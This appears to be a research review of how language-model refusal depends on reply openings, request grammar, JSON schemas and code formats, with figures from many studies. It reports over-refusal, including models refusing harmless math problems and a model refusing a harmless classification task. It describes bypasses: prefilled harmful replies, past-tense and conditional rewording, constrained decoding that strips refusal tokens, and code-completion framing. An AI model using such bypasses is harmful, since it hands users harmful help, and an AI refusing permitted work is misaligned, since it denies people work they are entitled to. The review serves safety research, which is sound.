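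Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training. To test the idea for mathematics, they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a training mix, retrained the model from an intermediate checkpoint, and supplied "chicken" as the opening. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, close to the 38.3% it reached with the original word. An opening can thus get its effect from the text it appeared with in training, regardless of its meaning.

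They did not repeat the experiment for refusal. Their evidence for safety is only a correlation between the model's internal states and those for particular kinds of training text. The effect also appeared only in Olmo among the models tested. In two Qwen3 base models, apologies and agreements worked as they did in Olmo, but the new-paragraph acknowledgement lowered refusal of unsafe requests.

### Deep inside a harmful reply

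A base model has had no refusal training of the usual kind, so the more pressing question is what happens to a trained chat model that is already well into a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues prefilled replies with harmful text of increasing length and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. In open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, 25 tokens were enough to bring refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, held out longer but fell below 25% at 100 tokens. (The phrase search misses a model that steers its answer somewhere harmless without apologizing, so these figures may overstate the loss.)

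Their classifiers worked better at an inserted assistant header than at the last ordinary word, and the gap widened as the reply got longer. The state at the header became more useful for telling harmful replies from harmless ones, while the state at the last word became less useful. Just after the prompt, the two groups overlapped even at the header.

The signal may be clearer at the header because the model has seen more evidence of harm by then. The harmful conversations came from a collection in which many requests are disguised, and a long harmful answer makes the harm much more explicit than such a request does. The clearer signal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had understood the request all along.

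With 500 tokens of a harmful answer in place, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests when it continued the answer directly, and 90.8% when the header was inserted first. The header returned Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%. During ordinary generation on seven harmless benchmarks, the header triggered a refusal in at most 0.6% of cases. The rate was 6.2% on XSTest's requests, which are deliberately written to sound alarming.

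These results show that the model recognizes harmful content and that its refusals also depend on the chat format. The header is identical after a harmful reply and a harmless one, so the difference in refusal must come from the content. But harmful content leads to a refusal far more often once the header is there. In the threshold model, the harm score s can be high in the middle of a reply, but the push towards refusal, b, is low there and high at the start of a turn.

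### Does the model continue only for coherence?

On a more charitable reading of prefill failures, the model still represents the answer as harmful but completes it because an abrupt refusal would be an unlikely continuation. Ordinary text rarely reverses itself in the middle of a sentence, so a model trained to predict text will tend to finish a sentence once it has begun.

Some of the evidence suggests that a reply's first words can pull a model toward compliance even when it can still recognize harm. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing defense that asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. With the same 500-token prefills, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused unaided, but when asked this question it flagged 99.2% of the AdvBench cases. It also flagged 20.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, but no more than 3.4% on any other harmless benchmark, so it wasn't just agreeing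 with every accusation. The first words can also pull a model toward refusal, as when Olmo refused harmless requests after an apology.

Earlier text in a reply also limits the effect of a later cue in mathematics, where the content is harmless. Inserting Olmo's reasoning word at the start of the first or second paragraph raised the model's accuracy from 38% to about 70%. Inserting it at the start of a later paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

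The two versions of Olmo's acknowledgement mean the same thing, and a refusal would follow either equally naturally, so coherence in the everyday sense can't account for their different effects. But different kinds of text followed each layout in training. "Coherence" for a language model includes habits learned from such patterns, and these can depend on details that a human reader would ignore.

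The classifier results also count against the view that the model keeps judging the harm throughout the answer but can't act on its judgment. If that were so, one would expect the judgment to be easy to read at the ordinary words of the answer, but it is much easier to read at the header. This isn't decisive, because the state at an ordinary word also has to carry a lot of information about what comes next, and a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Asking the model a question or inserting a header also does two things at once, prompting a fresh assessment and supplying a natural place to refuse.

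The most likely explanation is that the model can still judge whether the content is harmful but doesn't reliably use that judgment while it is continuing an answer. This is a milder failure than not recognizing harm, but the user receives a harmful answer in either case.

### Training refusal to hold later in the reply

If refusal training left the habit of continuing a harmful answer unchanged, further training should be able to change it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 deliberately incoherent examples in which the assistant begins a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal, often mid-sentence. Half the time an example was drawn for training, it included up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the other half it included none. After finetuning on these examples and on ordinary instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 2.8% of harmful requests after a 5-token prefill, down from 42.1%,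 and with 4.5% after a 40-token prefill, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

So a model can learn to refuse even when that breaks with how its reply began, but this ability may itself depend on the position in the reply. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training with much longer prefills, the refusal rate fell steadily with length, to roughly 40% on average at 500 tokens. The effect was also fragile. In Gemma 2 9B, 50 steps of finetuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

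Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect without training on interrupted answers. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that limits how far a model moves from a reference copy of itself. Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts the training pairs from easy to hard, divides them into three stages and makes the current model the new reference after each stage. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that others had modified to remove refusals.

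To see how deep the training went, they measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply had become:

δ(t) = log P_before(token t) − log P_after(token t)

Both probabilities are conditioned on the request and the preceding part of the unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average δ was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to making a token about 27 times less likely and about 8,000 times less likely, respectively.

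The effect of standard DPO therefore also extended past the opening of the reply. This is probably because the rejected replies in preference data are complete harmful answers, so training can directly lower the probability of their later words, which supervised examples of refusal never contain.

| Compliance under prefill | Before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
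| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

All three models became more resistant to prefills and refused few or no harmless XSTest requests. The gains on direct harmful requests were largest in categories that were rare in the training data, which suggests that the models learned something fairly general about harmful content. But resetting the reference also lets a model move further from where it started, so part of the rise in δ may reflect stronger training. δ also doesn't predict resistance very closely. Kumar and colleagues found that total suppression roughly tripled in every model, but compliance under prefill fell by more than half in Qwen and by less than a third in Llama.

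Results from another defense vary even more between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models against harmful prompts that disguise or manipulate the request, and also tests them with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Average compliance across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama 3 8B still complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of the requests. Training against deceptive prompts therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to stop once it has begun to comply.

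### Which models still accept a prefill

Some developers have dealt with the problem by removing the feature. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to programmers as a way to get JSON or keep Claude in character, and allowed it except when the model was using extended thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a request with a prefilled reply returns an error on the current models, as it already did on Fable 5.1, and tells programmers to put such instructions in the system prompt. People outside the company therefore cannot repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 experiment on these models.

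Other developers still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the reference for deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro, lists it as a beta feature that lets programmers write the start of the model's reasoning as well as the start of its answer. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide for programmers, presents it as a standard feature of the company's service. With open-weight models, the developer's policy hardly matters, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues from.

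Blocking prefills protects users of a service but doesn't change what the model has learned. The model may be just as likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started one, and other methods, such as an output schema that fixes the first characters, can still control how a reply begins.

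## The grammar and wording of the request

People can ask for the same content in many ways, such as a command, a question or a hypothetical. In one study, all 16 chat models tested complied with harmful requests more often when they weren't phrased as commands. Some of this effect comes from the training data. But rewording a request can also change what the user seems to want, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to grammar alone.

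### How grammar can become a cue

If the request in nearly every refusal example is phrased as a command, a rule to refuse only harmful commands fits the examples as well as a rule to refuse all harmful requests. A model trained on them can then learn to refuse based on both the harm and the command form.

Models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject matter. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) finetuned OLMo 2 models on simple facts, giving each type of fact (a person's occupation, say, or a book's author) its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter chat model then gave the expected answer 94% of the time. It still did so 93% of the time when antonyms replaced key words and the sentence no longer made sense, but only 40% of the time when the fact appeared in a pattern belonging to another type. Some unrelated sentence patterns also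 made OLMo 2 7B refuse harmful requests less often, and others made it refuse them more often.

### The same request in eight forms

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that GPT-4o complied with 1% of harmful requests when they were made directly and 88% when they were reworded as past-tense questions, with twenty attempts per request. The rewording usually turns a command into a question as well as changing the tense.

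Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the 100 harmful commands in JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless ones on related topics, in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional (a hypothetical), a version built around a noun instead of a verb, and questions in the present, past and future tenses and in the passive voice. They then tested 16 chat models from eight families, each with its own chat template.

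Phrasing requests in the conditional raised compliance most in every model, with increases over commands ranging from 15 percentage points in Tulu 3 70B to 71 in Apertus 8B. Turning a command into a question also raised compliance, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further. In three of the eight families, the larger model had the bigger increase, so larger models were not reliably safer.

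Counting a request as successful if any of ten attempts succeeds can magnify these differences. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest increase was 60 points over ten attempts, but 24 points when the model gave a single reply, choosing the most likely token at each step.

In the single-reply test, Gemma refused all 100 harmful commands and 76 of the harmful conditionals. It refused 25 of the harmless commands and 8 of the harmless conditionals. For both kinds of content, it refused conditionals less often than commands, as the threshold model predicts if a command adds to b, the frame's push towards refusal. Phrasing a request as a command isn't enough by itself to cause refusal, since three other models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands.

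Klerings and colleagues also looked for the cue inside Gemma. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, and found a feature whose automatically generated label refers to commands. Strengthening this feature made Gemma refuse all 97 of the harmful requests it had answered in the other seven forms. Strengthening random features by the same amount produced refusals in 18% of cases. Weakening the command feature had much less effect and led Gemma to give harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands.

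The 100% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose features that should push the model towards refusal and then tuned the strength. Still, the comparison with random features suggests that the model's representation of how a request is phrased affects whether it refuses.

### What more varied training data changed

Most prompts in the post-training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3 end in commands, but that alone doesn't prove that the data caused the models to comply more when a request's grammar changes. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 have a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both families still have this problem. The count also covers only commands and questions, so it doesn't measure how often the data includes refusals of conditionals, the form that raised compliance the most.

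A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Klerings and colleagues finetuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tulu 3's supervised data. They trained one version without safety examples, one with refusals of commands only, and one with refusals of requests in varied forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the training mix for the last two. The table gives each version's harmful compliance over ten attempts.

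| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Refusals of commands only | Refusals of varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun-based | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

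Refusals of commands carried over well to statements, partly to questions and hardly at all to conditionals. With varied examples, average compliance across the eight forms fell from 41% to about 12%. The grammar of the safety examples therefore strongly affects which requests the model refuses.

The safety examples caused only part of the difference. Without any of them, the model complied with 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands. Training on refusals of commands widened that gap from 52 points to 85. The original gap may come from pretraining, since some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training. Or conditionals may be easier to answer in a way the judge counts as harmful.

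The varied examples also weakened refusal of commands, with compliance rising from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because fewer of the refusal examples were commands, while the ordinary data still consisted mostly of commands with helpful answers. A larger dataset might avoid the problem. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than 3 points, but those tests aren't designed to detect over-refusal.

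Training a model to refuse later in its reply protects it much less against changes in a request's grammar than against prefills. Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on harmful answers that break off into refusals, the method that had made Llama 2 more resistant to prefills. With this training, the largest increase in compliance from a change of grammar fell only from 25 points to 19.

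### Harmless cues that cause refusal

Wording can also make a model refuse when the content is harmless. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts of a harmful training request "refusal triggers". When the harm was removed from the training requests, these triggers alone made their version of Llama 3 refuse about 71% of them.

GPT-4o rewrote these harmless requests in three ways to test how closely a request had to match the training data to be refused. The tested model still refused 70.56% of requests when the rewrite changed the words but kept the same people, things and actions. It refused 64.26% when GPT-4o could drop one of these elements, and 45.38% when GPT-4o could drop any number of them. The exact wording mattered little. The model had mostly learned to refuse certain harmless subjects and actions, such as retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet, because they had appeared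 in harmful requests.

Xue and colleagues then trained one model with 248 such harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, and another with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model trained with Alpaca refused 95.75% of school math problems and 57.22% of the requests in Koala, a set of ordinary dialogue. The model trained with the 248 matched examples refused 0.99% and 21.11%. One possible explanation is that Alpaca looks so different from the harmful data that the model could learn to answer requests resembling Alpaca and refuse most others.

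The matched examples weakened refusal of harmful requests somewhat, with compliance on SORRY-Bench at 7.95%, compared with 1.36% for the Alpaca version. These rates are approximate because Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. The extreme refusal of math problems also depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, neither version refused any math problems, although the Alpaca version still refused far more harmless requests that sounded alarming.

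The form of the refusal in the training examples matters too. Kim and Kim found less over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B after training on rationales without an apology, and they also tried several other forms. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with the safe requests in XSTest and the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

| Form of the training refusals | Safe requests answered | Harmful requests fulfilled |
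|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement in the middle | 58% | 3% |
| Refusal statement at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

The thank-you phrase contains no refusal, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the apology. This suggests that much of the over-refusal comes from starting every safety reply the same way. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and the model can link it to any word that often appears in harmful requests. A rationale that names the action gives the model more information about what made the request harmful.

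Kim and Kim tested the link to individual words directly. Of the 256 harmful examples, they added a refusal statement only to the 51 or so whose request contained a chosen word, and used rationales alone for the rest. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as questions about photography. Models with the statement attached to other words answered 88% to 90% of the same questions. The result was less clear for "money", where attaching the statement to any of the five words reduced the number of harmless questions the model answered.

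Commercial models have largely stopped apologizing when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, and in 0–4% by early 2026. But the result with the thank-you phrase suggests that over-refusal could persist if a developer replaces the apology with another fixed opening.

### Neutral instructions

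Adding neutral instructions to an otherwise unchanged harmful request can also lower refusal. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) found this effect in models of various types and sizes. In Qwen3 1.7B, steering the internal state with a direction computed without such instructions didn't restore refusal once they were added, but directions related to instructions and not to refusal did. The added text had apparently changed how the model represents refusal, so a direction measured in plain requests may not work in other prompts.

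This fits Wei and colleagues' idea that following instructions competes with refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives a more specific example with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The study measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I". On 154 questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused, an instruction about the answer format reduced this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05, while text assigning the model a role did not have this effect. However, a request for a single letter makes a reply beginning with "I" less likely whether or not the model has recognized any harm. A letter also gives the user much less help than a written explanation.

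### Does the new wording ask for the same thing?

Grammar can change the apparent purpose of a request or how much detail it calls for. Complying with a command to write a threatening letter means producing the letter, but a question about how people used to write such letters is about history and can be answered with a general description. A model that refuses the command and answers the question hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

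This may explain some of the past-tense effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried future-tense questions, which raised compliance to 61% in GPT-4o and 5% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88% and 53% for the past tense. They suggest that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history, or that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past. OpenAI's o1 models also complied with many past-tense requests but often gave less specific answers, a difference that a yes-or-no judgment of compliance can miss.

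Gemma 2 2B refused 98 of the 100 harmful statements even though they weren't commands, which also suggests that grammar is not the whole explanation. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements may both express the harmful aim more openly than the other forms. When they repeated their search for internal features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found features labeled as relating to instructions or guidance, not specifically to commands. These models may be responding to how directly someone asks for help.

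Replacing a single word with a synonym changes much less about a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) made such replacements in requests to eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless requests that the models had refused, replacing one alarming word lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. They counted deletions of whole phrases separately, because removing a phrase such as "without getting caught" changes the request.

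In harmful requests, replacing the word that named the harm lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. The measured harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04, so most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful help. Refusal in these models therefore depends partly on vocabulary, even when the meaning stays nearly the same. The evidence is limited because language models, not people, checked that the meaning had stayed the same. For a quarter of the harmful requests, the researchers could not find a synonym that kept the meaning and had no association with harm, so the test could not separate wording from content for those requests.

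## JSON, schemas and code

Rewording a request still leaves the reply in ordinary prose, but software that uses a language model often needs JSON or code. Refusal training examples rarely come in those formats, so if refusal depends on the chat format, it should weaken when the model replies in JSON or code. Hardly any studies have compared the same harmful requests in JSON and in prose. There is more evidence for code, but most of it compares requests that also differ in content.

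### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

When a developer asks for JSON in the prompt, the model can still refuse, either by replying in prose or by writing the refusal into one of the fields.

A developer can also enforce the format through constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each field accepts. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid records. After each token, the software determines which tokens could come next in a valid record and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of a record but not halfway through a field name.

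If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

p'(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three tokens. "I" begins a refusal, "{" begins a record and "[" begins a list. The schema accepts a record or a list. Model A has strong refusal training and model B has none, and both receive the same harmful request.

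| Token | Model A, free | Model A, constrained | Model B, free | Model B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.97 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| "{" | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| "[" | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Without the constraint, model A would almost certainly refuse and model B would almost certainly answer. Under the constraint, their first tokens have identical probabilities. A count of refusals at this step would be zero for both models, but only because of the schema. Only Z still differs, at 0.03 for A and 0.96 for B. Recording Z shows how likely the model was to reply outside the format, although a low Z may also mean that it would have begun with a helpful sentence such as "Here is the record."

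The schema also constrains every later token, so the types of its fields affect whether the model can refuse. In a free-text field, the model can still write that it won't help, although the reply's fixed opening can weaken refusal. If every field takes a number or a choice from a fixed list, the model has nowhere to write a refusal.

Security researchers have shown that enforcing an output format can produce harmful output from models that would otherwise refuse. This is a risk for anyone running a model, but it doesn't show that refusal training failed to carry over to JSON. Even a model whose refusals depended only on content would stop refusing if software removed every token it could refuse with. A test of what the model learned has to leave it a way to decline, either by requesting the format without enforcing it or by including a refusal option in the schema.

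### How services make room for a refusal

Commercial services usually provide a way to refuse outside the schema. When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024, it added a separate refusal value to the response. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, explains that a refusal may not fit the developer's schema, so it gets its own field, which software can check before it reads the record. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The response is labeled as a refusal, and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic also includes the category of policy behind the refusal and warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a system that only monitors errors will miss it.

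On these services, a strict schema doesn't rule out a refusal. But a refusal is not always evidence about the model's training. A comment in OpenAI's sample code attributes the refusal message to the company's "safety system", and the code separately handles cases where a content filter stops the output partway through. A researcher who counts refusals through such a service may partly be measuring safeguards outside the model.

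Turning on a schema can also change the input, because Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. Neutral instructions can lower refusal even when the reply is in prose, so a difference between prose and JSON might come from this added text. The field names are also part of the request. According to Anthropic, a field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. A careful comparison would therefore describe the same fields in the prose condition but ask for ordinary paragraphs.

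### Prose and JSON compared

The closest thing to a matched comparison uses unanswerable questions instead of harmful ones. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models received the post's like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, so any description of people's opinions would be made up.

Usman asked for the answer in three formats: a few sentences of prose, JSON in which the model could mark any field as lacking evidence, and JSON with required fields and no such option. Both JSON formats were requested but not enforced, so a model could still break them. The table shows how often each model made up an answer. Most entries are based on 40 trials.

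| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented an answer in prose. In JSON, it always invented one when the schema had no way to decline, but declined every time the schema allowed it. The model could evidently still detect in JSON that it had no evidence. Testing only the schema without a way to decline would have made it look as though the model's honesty had failed to carry over to JSON.

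Required fields had the opposite effect on Haiku. It invented an answer in about half of the prose trials, but when given required fields it abandoned JSON all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill them in honestly. Opus also broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. The results for the open models are less informative because most of these models nearly always invented an answer in prose too, which left little room for the format to make them less honest.

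A second test used customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented information in every trial where the fields were required and in no others. It did so mainly in the field for the customer's mood, which accepted only values from a fixed list. In the free-text field for a quotation, it always wrote that no quotation was available. None of the Claude models invented anything in any format. Sonnet had made up the public's reaction in 90% of the earlier JSON trials, but with the tickets it refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned a valid JSON record of its own design, with one field stating that the data was insufficient and another giving the reason. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't avoiding the task.

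Sonnet's results show that the effect of a format can depend on the content. The same may be true of refusal, so that switching to JSON leads a model to comply with some kinds of harmful request but not others. The rates don't carry over to refusal, though, because admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests involve different training examples. Usman's formats also differ in more than syntax, since the JSON versions call for specific items, such as a quotation, that a short prose answer can leave out.

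Usman then enforced the schema through constrained decoding in five open models. Even when the schema let the models mark fields as lacking evidence, they never did so for the three fields describing the reaction, in 40 trials each. Two of them were able to produce that option, since they used it a total of 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was. Including a way to decline in a schema therefore helps only if the model has learned to use it.

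An explicit instruction doesn't always solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the prose task, telling models not to guess people's feelings reduced made-up answers from 39% to 4%. With required JSON fields, the same instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three open models, but it stopped Phi-4, another open model, from inventing anything. Each of these models had only ten trials.

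*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) compared asking models for JSON with enforcing it. Four open models each processed 300 restaurant orders, some of them unsafe, such as a dish containing something the customer was allergic to. The schema always included one status for rejecting unsafe orders and another for asking the customer to clarify.

| Model | Bad orders accepted, JSON requested | Bad orders accepted, JSON enforced |
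|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of all 300 orders, including the harmless ones. Enforcement did not make any model accept more bad orders, and Gemma and Llama accepted fewer, by a margin larger than chance would explain. So constrained decoding doesn't necessarily make a model less careful when the schema includes a way to refuse. But Li also counted orders for dishes that weren't on the menu as bad, nobody in the test had bad intentions, and there was no prose condition. A model that correctly rejects an allergen may behave differently when asked for malware.

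Models sometimes break a requested format to refuse a harmless task. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), researchers asked a model to classify 200 items and return the results in a structured format. It returned valid results for 192. The other eight replies were prose, either refusals or messages encouraging someone to seek help. A study that discarded replies it couldn't parse, as many data pipelines do, would have dropped all eight and found no refusals.

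These results make it hard to predict how requiring JSON changes refusal. A model may comply in JSON, refuse in JSON or drop the format and refuse in prose, and its behavior can vary with the model, the content and the fields available. Measuring the effect of JSON on refusal would require giving one model the same harmful and harmless requests and having it answer in prose, in JSON with a refusal option and in JSON without one.

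### The cost of a format to reasoning

Refusals could also fall because a rigid format makes the model worse at thinking. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested the effect of format on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% when it could write freely and 51% in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. With 100 problems, that difference could be due to chance. The model solved 34% when the prompt described a long, detailed JSON schema, and 10% when it had to reply through a function call (also known as a tool call).

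Most of the drop under forced function calling probably comes from the model having no space to reason before it answers. GPT-4o-mini typically wrote 752 tokens per problem when it could write freely. When it had to call the function, it typically wrote 328, with no reasoning before the call. When Fan made the function optional, the model rarely used it and solved 57% of the problems. The larger GPT-4o solved 17% when the JSON record had only an answer field and 59% when it also had a reasoning field.

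Stronger models can be unaffected by the JSON format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89% of problems in both free text and detailed JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% in free text to 53% in detailed JSON, mainly because its longer JSON replies ran into the output limit. With four times the limit, it solved 84%.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, found that constrained decoding can even improve accuracy, by up to 4% on several tasks, including the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. This is compatible with Fan's results, which also showed little effect on GSM8K, so the drop in performance seems to occur mainly when a problem is hard for the model. Fan did not test the kind of constrained decoding that Geng and colleagues used, so it is not clear whether the gains would extend to harder problems.

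How much a restrictive format weakens refusal depends on how hard the harm is to recognize. A request that names a weapon is probably easy to judge, and a model should be able to refuse it without much thought. A disguised request may take some reasoning. The base version of Olmo 3, for example, refused far more unsafe requests when the opening of its reply led it to reason first. If a format leaves no room for that reasoning, the model may comply because it hasn't noticed the harm, even if it would refuse in JSON once it had.

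The loss of ability can also hide a loss of refusal. If a model refuses less often in JSON but gives worse answers there, a judge that counts only useful harmful answers might find the same harmful-compliance rate in both formats.

Researchers can check for both problems. They can let the model reason freely before it writes the record. In Fan's tests, this restored about 80% of the lost accuracy in Haiku and 87% in GPT-4o-mini. If it also restores refusals, the missing reasoning probably caused their loss. To measure how much general ability the model has lost, researchers can give it harmless tasks of similar difficulty in the same format.

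### Requests in words and requests in code

A request involving code can be harmful because the program does damage when run, as malware does, or because an otherwise harmless program contains harmful text, such as a threat, that could just as well appear in prose.

Putting harmful text inside a program is the cleaner test of whether format affects refusal, because the text can stay the same while the format around it changes. *CodeAttack* (2024) reported that models often produced harmful content when a request was written as a code-completion task, even if they refused it in ordinary language.

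Malware has no real equivalent in prose. An explanation of how it works is different content, and usually less dangerous because the reader still has to build the program. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 collections of malicious-code prompts and found that some mix requests for programs with requests for explanations, so a single refusal rate can combine two different behaviors.

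Young and Moody also cite their own unpublished tests of 13 models specialized for coding. These models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matched requests for harmful programs, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If refusal followed the amount of harm, the models would refuse the programs more often, since a working program is ready to use. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues for this reason that coding models should meet a higher standard of refusal than general chat models.

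The gap is consistent with models learning to associate code with compliance, but the models may also have been less able to recognize harm in a technical specification than in a question about malware. The smallest gap was 4.5 points, which shows that a model can treat the two kinds of request almost alike. The tests aren't public yet, so nobody else can check how closely the requests matched.

*RMCBench*, an older benchmark, always asks for a malicious program but varies the input. Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave its 473 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some prompts described the program in words, and others supplied malicious code for the model to complete or translate into another programming language.

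| What the model received | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description with openly malicious terms | 80 | 60.80% |
| Description without such terms | 102 | 28.43% |
| Description without such terms, plus a jailbreak template | 100 | 36.18% |
| Malicious program with parts missing | 100 | 15.36% |
| Malicious program to translate | 91 | 7.29% |

Overall, the models refused 40.36% of the requests in words and 11.52% of those with code. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may give less weight to malicious purposes when the input is code.

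The overall figures overstate the effect of code, though. Some requests in words use openly malicious terms, which raise the average refusal rate for that group, while a program with missing parts may contain no such terms. Compared with only the descriptions that avoid those terms, asking for code completion lowers refusal by about 13 points instead of 29. Vocabulary seems to matter more than the completion format here, since descriptions with malicious terms were refused 32 points more often than descriptions without them. The groups of prompts describe different sets of programs, so neither difference isolates a single cause.

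The harm also differs because the user already has part or all of the program. A somewhat lower refusal rate could therefore be reasonable, but refusing only 7% or 15% of requests involving malware is hard to justify for that reason alone.

Code input doesn't lower refusal in every task. *RedCode*, a 2024 benchmark for AI agents that run code, found that agents rejected risky operations more often when the input was code than when it was ordinary language. These agents had to carry out an operation instead of writing a program, and a specific dangerous command may be easier to recognize in code than in a loose description.

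The models in RMCBench are also several generations old, and newer collections don't yet provide an equivalent comparison. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) contains 1,554 prompts, which five language models sorted by majority vote into requests for programs and requests for knowledge. These prompts could be used for a better test, but the paper doesn't report refusal rates.

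*Code as a Weapon* also draws on other collections, including one of 1,377 prompts that look like ordinary requests from developers and never state a harmful aim. A model may comply with these because the prompt gives no sign of harm, so they test whether the model recognizes harm more than whether refusal carries over to code. Separating the two would require pairs of requests for the same program, one in words and one as partial code, with the purpose equally clear in both.

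### What refusing looks like in a code file

In a chat about programming, a model can refuse in the usual way, with a few sentences of prose. But some coding tools insert the model's output directly into a file, where an ordinary paragraph would stop the program from running. The model can still decline there by writing a comment, leaving the function empty, making the function stop with an error message, writing a harmless program instead, or producing nothing.

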